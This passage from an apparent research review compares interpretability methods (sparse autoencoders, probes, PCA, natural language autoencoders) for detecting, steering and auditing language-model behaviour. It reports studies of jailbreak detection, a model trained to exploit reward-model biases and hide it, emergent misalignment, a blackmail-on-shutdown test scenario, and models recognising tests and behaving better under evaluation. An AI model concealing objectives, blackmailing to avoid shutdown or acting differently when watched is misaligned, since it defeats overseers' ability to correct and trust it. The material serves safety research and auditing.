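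A sparse autoencoder could drop the second direction entirely and still explain about 95% of the variance, and no probe on its latents could then recover the lost information. But it may also have a latent that already matches the property. A probe would then need to learn very few weights, which should help when labels are scarce or wrong, or when the text changes after training.

### Probes built from latents

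Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation on the last token of each text. Each latent probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The ordinary methods were logistic regression on the raw activation, regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

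Kantamneni and colleagues measured what a researcher would gain by adding latent probes to these tools. For each task, they selected the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data, once with latent probes available and once without. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding latent probes lowered the average test AUC slightly. Among the ordinary methods, logistic regression on the raw activation was most often the best.

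Kantamneni and colleagues made probing harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half the labels. On average, latent probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these settings.

They also changed the text between training and testing on eight tasks, and ordinary logistic regression usually held up better. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent responds mainly to the English words, a limit missing from its description.

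An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for latents when the probe used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern at first. Latent probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of tasks when both read the last token, and on 19.6% when the latent probes could use every token. But this fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to read, so much of the apparent advantage came from reading more of the text.

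The most favourable case for latents involved bad labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, presumably because the autoencoder was not trained on the wrong labels. But the two had about the same accuracy across the whole test set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

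These results come from dictionaries trained in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight successive designs and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply when it would normally refuse. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking the model only to count the words.

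The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples tested whether a detector would work on requests unlike those it had learned from. These came from different datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless rewordings.

| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Probe on about 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse |
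| Single best latent | Much worse, even on the training set | Worse than the linear probe |

Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting a probe on a few meaningful latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data that a dense probe would pick up. Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half the gap.

Part of the cause is lost information, since a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse on new kinds of request than one trained on the real activation. It is less clear why the latents themselves fell short. The dictionary may have failed to learn the model's concept of harmful intent, or the model may have no single concept of it and the linear probe may combine many others.

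The comparison was slightly unfair to the latents, because Smith and colleagues had used them to clean the data. Inspecting the latents showed that only the harmless examples included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Removing such differences before training probably helped the linear probe on new requests.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the discussion of these results that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is good. Even if an autoencoder split every activation completely into understandable latents, a probe on a few of them might generalise no better than a dense probe. Marks thinks a fairer test would be to have a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which latents the detector may use.

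Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to this, with a language model in place of the person. On three tasks where latent probes performed poorly when the text changed, the language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the drop caused by the changed text. Marks's point still limits what we can conclude about dictionaries in general, but for a company choosing a detector for harmful requests today, the linear probe is the better starting point.

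### New combinations of known concepts

Linear probes can fail too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when concepts appear in combinations absent from the training data.

The three features in a plane from the first section show the problem. Suppose a probe has to detect feature 1, and the training data contain only two combinations, features 1 and 2 together (labeled yes) and features 2 and 3 together (labeled no). The three possible pairs form an equilateral triangle. The boundary halfway between the two training points passes through the third pair, features 1 and 3, so the probe can't classify it.

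In this case a better straight boundary exists, and more varied data would reveal it. But no straight boundary is correct if the features vary in strength and the probe has to detect whether feature 1 is above half strength. The correct boundary then has a corner, with one side parallel to feature 2's direction and the other parallel to feature 3's.

Sparse methods should be able to deal with such corners, because they choose different latents in different regions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the potential gain with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. Formulas from the theory of sparse recovery suggest that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts and a linear one about 20,000. (These figures leave out unknown constants, so only the large difference between them is informative.)

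They then tested this on artificial activations with known concepts, withholding some combinations from training. When they supplied the true directions and searched for the best sparse coefficients for each activation separately, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97% at every size they tried, so the task is solvable. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes, and replacing their encoders with the slower search barely helped because the learned directions were wrong. A classical method that alternates between searching for coefficients and updating the directions reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for the linear probe, but fell behind the probe with thousands of concepts.

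Nobody has shown this failure in a real language model, because no public dataset withholds known combinations of concepts from ordinary text. On ordinary classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, the linear probe 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. Barin-Pacela and colleagues expected this order, but the margins are small, and the linear probe is within 0.2 percentage points of the best method without needing a dictionary.

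### Locating a variable by swapping it

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To find where a model stores a variable it does use, researchers change the variable and check whether the output changes as it should. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a standard test.

In one multiple-choice question, the correct answer is the fourth option, D. A second question labels its options P, Q, R and S, and its correct answer is the second option, Q. The researcher runs the model on both questions and copies some components of the activation from the second run into the first. If those components hold the position of the correct answer, the model should now output B, the letter of the second option in the first question. If they hold the answer letter, it should output Q. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output, so a method has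 to separate these two closely related variables to score well.

Every method that Mueller and colleagues compared uses labels, except swapping the whole activation. For raw coordinates, principal components and autoencoder latents, a training step uses labels to learn which components to swap. Distributed alignment search, which is fully supervised, also uses labels to learn the directions themselves.

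On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the supervised subspace scored 88 for the answer letter in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers. Raw coordinates scored 82, PCA 78, the autoencoder 70, and swapping the whole activation 63. At each method's best layer, raw coordinates scored highest of the four methods at 99, followed by PCA at 98, the supervised subspace at 94 and the autoencoder at 89. Swapping the whole activation scored 100 at its best layer, so the best-layer scores for this variable are weak evidence of how well a method isolates it.

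The next table averages results over layers, then over Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and all the variables in each task. The second task consists of simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. The third is the RAVEL test described earlier, with a city's continent, country and language as the facts.

| Task | Supervised subspace | Raw coordinates | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
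|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82 | 75 | 75 | 63 | 55 |
| Colour questions | 86 | 75 | 57 | 66 | 57 |
| RAVEL | 65 | 59 | 54 | 56 | 48 |

PCA does no better on the colour questions than swapping everything. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which the table leaves out, it scored 22 for the answer letter, compared with 86 for the supervised subspace. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA did poorly because they computed the components from only about 100 examples. A sample of 100 activations varies in at most 99 directions, while Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. The public autoencoders were trained on far more text. Computing the components from a large general sample might therefore improve PCA's results on this task.

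No method did well on arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, every method performed at chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the supervised subspace scored 54, raw coordinates 47, the autoencoder 38 and PCA 37. The models may not add by carrying, in which case a low score is the right result.

More flexible supervised methods get higher scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team added a simple nonlinear step to the training of the supervised subspace. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the RAVEL scores from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language.

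However, according to the competition report, a sufficiently expressive method can "locate" a variable that the model doesn't have, because the method itself learns to compute it. A high score on the carrying variable from such a method would be hard to interpret. PCA and sparse autoencoders are less prone to this problem because they fix their directions before anyone chooses the target.

### Changing what the model does

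A common supervised steering direction is the difference of means, which is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it.

The best direction for detection can be a poor one for steering. In the earlier example with two groups of requests, the group means differ by 1 along the first direction and by 0.5 along the second. The best probe divides each difference by the variance along that direction, which gives weights of 1 and 50. The probe points almost entirely along the second direction, 62 degrees from the difference of means. Adding a large multiple of this probe direction would push the activation far outside its normal range. The first principal component classifies much worse but is only 21 degrees from the difference of means.

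Another commenter on the DeepMind results described experiments from 2023 with consistent findings. Probes classified well, but their directions were no use for steering or removing a concept. The difference of means did well at both classification and steering, while PCA was worse at prediction but still quite good at changing behaviour. PCA can only do this if the concept is the main way the examples differ. Otherwise its first component captures something else, such as text length or topic.

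AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares steering methods on hundreds of named concepts in Gemma-2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning the model. The difference of means did much worse than these two but better than autoencoder latents, which did better than PCA directions. Mueller and colleagues see their own autoencoder results as consistent with this. Prompting is an option only when the user is willing to ask for the behaviour, so it does not help against a user who is trying to get round a safeguard.

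Results on suppressing unwanted behaviour are mixed. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Farrell and colleagues in which changing the relevant latents removed knowledge of bioweapons less effectively than existing methods. They also cite a code-generation task with few labelled examples, where deleting latents worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider such cases niche because a dictionary can easily capture a concept as simple as a regular expression.

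*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening the latents behind refusal made a model more resistant to jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones. But it also lowered the model's scores on general benchmarks, so this safeguard would make the model less useful even for people with harmless requests.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that these comparisons use the wrong latents. Researchers usually pick a latent whose description matches the concept, and that description is based on the text that activates the latent. But some latents mainly respond to the input, while others influence what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that dropping latents with little effect on the output makes steering two to three times as effective, which puts autoencoders in the range of supervised methods. The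 experiments by Wang and colleagues described earlier support this, since a similar selection more than doubled the steering scores.

In a May 2026 note in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner show that two latents with almost the same description can affect a model's answers differently. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two latents that responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red". Suppressing the other had no effect on this prompt, but it changed the answer to the code for blue when they asked for the web colour code for green.

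The two differ because the first feeds into latents for naming colours in several languages, while the second feeds into latents for writing colour codes. Goel and colleagues measured these connections by how strongly one latent's direction drives another, weighted by how often the two are active together.

They then assembled ten groups of three to five latents with similar descriptions. In each group, only one latent could change the answer to a given prompt. A Claude model ranked the latents from most to least likely to be that one. The score is 0 if the right latent always comes first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

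| Information given for each latent | Average rank of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard description was barely better than guessing, although Goel and colleagues had deliberately made the groups hard by choosing latents that looked alike. Information about downstream latents helped, but the ranking remained unreliable. Ten groups is also a small sample.

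The note also gives an example more relevant to safety, a test scenario in which a model learns that someone plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses. Of several latents related to desperation, only one fed into latents that suggested acting on desperation, and the others fed into latents for discussing it. Strengthening that one made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not. An auditor relying on the descriptions alone could have chosen the wrong latent to monitor for this behaviour.

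Selecting latents by their effects is a form of supervision that uses the model's outputs instead of human labels. The reply therefore shows that dictionaries contain useful steering directions, but not that the autoencoder's training alone identifies them.

### What belongs to PCA and what to supervision

We can use the MIB scores to estimate how much each part of a method contributes. Using labels to choose which raw coordinates to swap, instead of swapping all of them, adds 20 points on ARC-Easy, 18 on the colour questions and 11 on RAVEL. Also learning the directions from labels adds another 7, 11 and 6 points. Choosing the directions by variance, as PCA does, adds nothing on ARC-Easy and lowers the scores on the other two tasks by 18 and 5 points.

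PCA and raw coordinates both lead the autoencoder by 11 points on ARC-Easy, so PCA's lead is not evidence that principal components are good units. Both preserve the whole activation, whereas the autoencoder loses some of it. This advantage is small on RAVEL, where raw coordinates lead the autoencoder by only 3 points. Unlike raw coordinates, PCA also gives a short list of directions without labels or much computation, which is useful when the target accounts for much of the variance.

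Supervised methods need examples that separate the target from whatever usually accompanies it, and such examples may not exist even when the target is known. Marks gives the example of the profession classifier from SAEBench's SCR test, trained on biographies in which profession and gender always coincide. The labels can't show whether a probe has learned profession or gender, but a researcher with a sparse dictionary can still find the latents for gender and delete them. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well here, so the example is easier than it first seemed. But the same problem would arise with a model that tells people what they already believe, if the training examples never included a case where those beliefs differ from what the model represents as true.

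## When nobody knows what to look for, which method finds it?

No method reliably finds a problem that the investigator can't describe in advance. A sparse dictionary can help if it contains the right concept and the investigator can pick that concept out of thousands or millions of others. PCA and simple averages can help if the investigator can collect data in which the problem is the main thing that varies. Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, describe each activation in ordinary English. They did better than sparse autoencoders on one difficult audit, but the model's input text doesn't support most of the statements that the public versions produce.

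### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that the disappointing results for sparse autoencoders come from one kind of task, in which the researcher detects or steers towards a concept they have already named. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for the concept that answers it. That concept may be familiar, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing whether it attracts readers.

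Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues, who trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors that summarise texts such as headlines. They selected the latents that best predicted reader engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models, from prompting a language model, or from selecting coordinates of the original vectors. The last comparison matters most here because the coordinates contain all the information the autoencoder received but are hard to put into words.

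Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. A latent for protests that misses a third of the relevant headlines is a poor detector, but it is enough to suggest protests as a hypothesis. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test whether protests predict engagement, without relying on the latent.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, and that others may find the distinction too neat. The headline researchers could use engagement figures to select latents, but an auditor who doesn't know what the misbehaviour looks like has no such figures. The dictionary also has to contain the right concept.

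### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit by training Claude Haiku 3.5 on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditor succeeds only by identifying what connects the odd behaviours, which is that the model does what it believes reward models score highly.

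*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that solved the game 13% of the time, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

How much the sparse autoencoder helped depended on its training text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments by Bricken and colleagues, in which agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text left out the synthetic documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on generic text. It had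 latents for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no latent for reward-model bias.

This limits Peng and colleagues' argument to concepts that the dictionary has learned. Leaving out a rare feature adds very little to the reconstruction error, so training does little to make the autoencoder assign it a latent. In a wider comparison, *AuditBench* (2026) tested an investigating agent with different tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only vary the prompts and sample the answers.

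### Latents behind emergent misalignment

A more encouraging case for sparse autoencoders comes from finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect by finetuning on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause.

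Their autoencoder had 2.1 million latents and used activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each latent's average activation before and after finetuning on 44 prompts that might bring out the misbehaviour, then selected 1,000 latents with large increases. They added each selected latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model became misaligned. Subtracting the directions of the ten latents with the strongest effects made the misaligned models behave better.

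The most powerful latent responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. This suggests how narrow training could have such broad effects. A model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Finetuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, so the model also shows more of their other behaviour. Few investigators would have thought to look for sarcasm, so this is one of the better examples of discovery with a dictionary.

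However, the investigators already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. To see how much this helped, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read through. To find out which of the 100 affected behaviour, investigators would still need to know which behaviour to test.

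The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual misalignment test still scored 0%. That test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. But by then researchers already knew which latent to watch, and a simple probe is often better at detecting a known target.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models, so the result doesn't depend on one model or one dictionary. Finetuning strengthened latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single latents made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned ones almost to normal.

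### Reading a finetuning topic from an average

Ranking latents by their average change is one way to examine the difference between two models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the activation difference directly, without a dictionary. They ran a model and its finetuned version on 10,000 random texts unrelated to the finetuning, subtracted one set of middle-layer activations from the other, and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens.

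They then translated each average difference into words in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to name what the vector represents, and they added it to the activations while the model generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. For this model, the prompt produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the vector to the activations turned a joke about a barista into one about a "cozy cat coffee".

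An AI agent received these outputs for 33 finetuned models and tried to work out what each had learned. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant the answer had roughly the right topic.

| Information available to the agent | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Average differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
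| No average differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Averaging works because the difference on text i can be written as δ + ηᵢ, where δ is the same for every text and ηᵢ varies around zero with a typical length σ. Averaging over n texts leaves δ unchanged, while the average of the ηᵢ has a typical length of about σ/√n, or σ/100 when n is 10,000. Anything finetuning adds to every activation therefore stands out, and no one has to specify it in advance.

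The method would miss a behaviour with a rare trigger unless the investigator happened to choose texts that contain the trigger. If finetuning changes the model on only one text in 10,000, by a vector of length σ, that vector contributes σ/10,000 to the average, a hundredth of the remaining noise.

The traces also depend on how narrow the training is. They shrank considerably when Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten finetuning examples. When they added as many unrelated texts as finetuning examples, the agents no longer averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting and warn that narrowly finetuned models are unrealistic test cases. Wang and colleagues similarly concede that the brief, narrow finetuning in their own experiment made the relevant change unusually prominent.

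### Principal components of character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study how the characters a model can play differ from one another, a question with no obvious single answer. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. In each role, a model answered the same 240 questions under each of five instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role. They then averaged the activations over all the response tokens for each role and ran PCA on the averages.

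Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance between roles. The table lists the roles closest to each end of the first three components in Qwen 3 32B.

| Component | One end | Other end | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer | Role-playing to Assistant-like |
| Second | Swarm, hive, egregore | Procrastinator, amateur, teenager | Collective to individual |
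| Third | Caregiver, counselor, empath | Hacker, spy, saboteur | Empathetic to blunt? |

The standard scoring of principal components leaves out these two-ended descriptions. The first component is easy to name and orders the roles in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The model's default character, the helpful Assistant, lies close to one end of it. The later components are harder to name and differ more between models. The question mark in the last row is the researchers' own.

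Lu and colleagues then used this axis to monitor models during long conversations. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant end. Emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it, even when users weren't attempting a jailbreak. In Qwen, distance from the Assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers to a later request. Preventing activations from moving too far along the axis cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on the capability tests.

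However, the axis measures distance from the Assistant, which isn't the same as danger. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but demons give more harmful answers. For these experiments, Lu and colleagues also replaced the first principal component with the default activation minus the average over roles (a difference of means). They recommend this for other models because the first component might not always match the Assistant.

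### Why PCA can be legible on chosen data

On ordinary text, an activation reflects the topic, wording, position and much else, and PCA mixes them. Lu and colleagues' design removes most of this variation before PCA. Every role answers the same questions, so the questions affect every role's average almost equally, and subtracting the overall mean removes their effect. Averaging over more responses reduces differences in wording.

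Suppose that role, question and wording vary along three perpendicular directions, with variances of 1, 20 and 50. In the raw activations, wording is the first component, with 70% of the variance, and role has only 1.4%. Averaging 1,200 independent responses for each role removes the question's contribution and reduces the variance from wording to 50/1,200, or 0.04. Role is then the first component, with 96% of the remaining variance.

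The choice of examples matters as well. If a fraction p of the examples belongs to one group and the two group means are a distance D apart, the variance due to the contrast is

p(1 − p)D².

A group that makes up half of the data adds 0.25D² of variance, while one that makes up 1% adds 0.0099D², about 25 times less. So PCA can give a legible answer about a rare behaviour only if somebody first collects enough examples of it.

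Lu and colleagues didn't give PCA any information about which roles resembled the Assistant, so the axis was still a discovery. But they had to suspect already that character was worth studying. A sparse dictionary lets the investigator postpone deciding what to study, but it leaves far more components to search.

Averaging activations over each turn of a conversation can also shorten that search. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. They trained an autoencoder on the turn averages instead. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A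 language model chose the turn-averaged latents as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But the turn-averaged latents were worse for identifying a turn among ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary latents, because ordinary latents preserve more of the exact wording.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word and writes a description of four or five short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

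E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description and AR is the reconstructor.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It generates descriptions, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

This fails if the verbalizer starts as an unchanged copy of the model, because that copy has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text passages and guesses which features a language model would use to predict the next word. Both copies then train on these guesses paired with the real activations, and this alone explains 30–40% of the variance. When the two later train together, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to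 this starting style.

The finished NLAs for three Claude models explain 60–80% of the variance. We can't compare this directly with the figures for sparse autoencoders, partly because a description can run to about 500 tokens. At 16 bits per token, a description that long can hold 8,000 bits, about eight times the size of the sparse code discussed earlier for a GPT-2 activation. Some of the reconstruction also comes from quoting the text the model was reading, but we learn little from that about what the model did with the text.

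But the descriptions are easy to use. They can express whole statements, whereas the Jacobian lens gives single words, and nobody has to label a dictionary. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions included "Russian" long before the model switched, even where the prompt had given no real clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers untranslated, and they found such examples in the data.

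Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports signs that the model recognises tests without saying so. These signs appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. The rate changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model's sense of being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would react the same way. The experiments show that the model represents some difference between tests and real use, but not that it believes it is being tested.

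### NLAs in the hidden-objective audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model that exploits reward-model biases and gave an AI auditor different sets of tools to investigate it. The auditor won only if it found that the model knew about the biases. Anthropic reports that auditors without access to training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any version of the test. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

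The comparison favours the NLA in one respect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text, but they started the NLA from the misaligned model, so its weights already held what that model had learned about the invented Oxford study. The verbalizer might have detected chocolate in the activation and filled in the rest from its weights. This can still be useful to an auditor, since the knowledge does belong to the model, but it doesn't show that the activation contained the explanation.

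The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer named specific biases but never the general idea. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours auditors found. When auditors could search only the original training text, which contained the fake documents, the search worked well and NLAs added nothing. NLAs did raise the win rate when auditors could also search data from later training, because the auditors then searched mainly that data and searching alone worked less well.

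### How much of a description is true?

NLAs often make false statements about the text in front of the model. For a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme are more reliable than details, and that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They advise reading descriptions for their themes.

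In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that between 76% and 93% of statements from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models were either unsupported by the source text or contradicted by it. Yet the descriptions were informative enough that a language model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

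Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false statements during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported statements and writing faults both increased as reconstruction improved. Their test compares statements only with the source text, so it could count a correct statement about the model's own reasoning as unsupported. Many of the errors can't be explained this way, though, such as a description that gave a man three different real names, all wrong.

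### Carthage must be destroyed

Even if training for reconstruction doesn't make the descriptions true, it might remove errors from the warm start. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and tampering with Claude's initial guesses. In the simplest version, they added the Roman senator Cato's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of every guess. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence to every description, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the guesses, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

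Training removes any sentence that appears in every description, whether it is true or false, because the sentence uses up part of a limited length without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another.

In the third version, the researchers asked Claude for false guesses related to the text. The resulting NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as an ordinary one (70%). Another Claude model judged only 0.7% of this NLA's statements true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA, which had started at 21%. Better reconstruction doesn't imply more true statements across models either. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance, 61%, but 64% of its statements about themes were found to be true.

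False descriptions can work well because a reconstructor can learn to decode them. If a verbalizer writes "cat" for every dog and "dog" for every cat, a reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild each activation exactly as before. The same is true of any one-to-one recoding g of the descriptions, because a reconstructor that first undoes g has the same error. Low reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show that the descriptions are true. The warm start and the penalty for departing from it tie the words to their usual meanings.

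This also weakens the test described earlier, in which researchers rebuild activations from written descriptions to measure coverage and legibility together. The test works if the reader interprets the words as a person would. In an NLA, the reader trains alongside the writer, and the two can learn to rely on cues that would mislead anyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a secret code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed reconstruction. However, these checks don't rule out false statements, which keep their meaning when paraphrased or translated and so can still help reconstruction.

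As Šekrst and Geld put it, reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a description picked out its own activation from 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time after the researchers falsified one statement in it. Changing one token rotated the reconstructed activation by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real activation. If the change is unrelated to the existing error, it raises the squared error by only about 0.5%, so training penalizes it only slightly.

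Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal. The ordinary reward depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. If four directions (left, right, up and down) are equally likely, the true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half of them but gets no reward, because left and right average to zero. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. The statement "it is horizontal" now helps. On three open models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported statements. Flow-NLA still rewards a description for helping to predict the activation, so it can also reward a false but informative statement.

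## Can an incomplete decomposition show that something dangerous is absent?

An incomplete decomposition can't by itself show that a model contains nothing dangerous, though one readable component may be enough to reveal a problem. A problem could lie in the part of the activations that the decomposition leaves unexplained, or in a component that the reader doesn't recognise as dangerous. High coverage gives only limited reassurance, because a dangerous concept can be so rare that it hardly affects the variance.

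### Finding a problem and ruling one out

When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. So a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to overturn a clean result. (The direction might also have contained concepts that caused misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues doubt it.)

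The same experiment could not have shown that the model was safe, because even if the rate had stayed at 0%, the model might have recognised the tests through some other direction.

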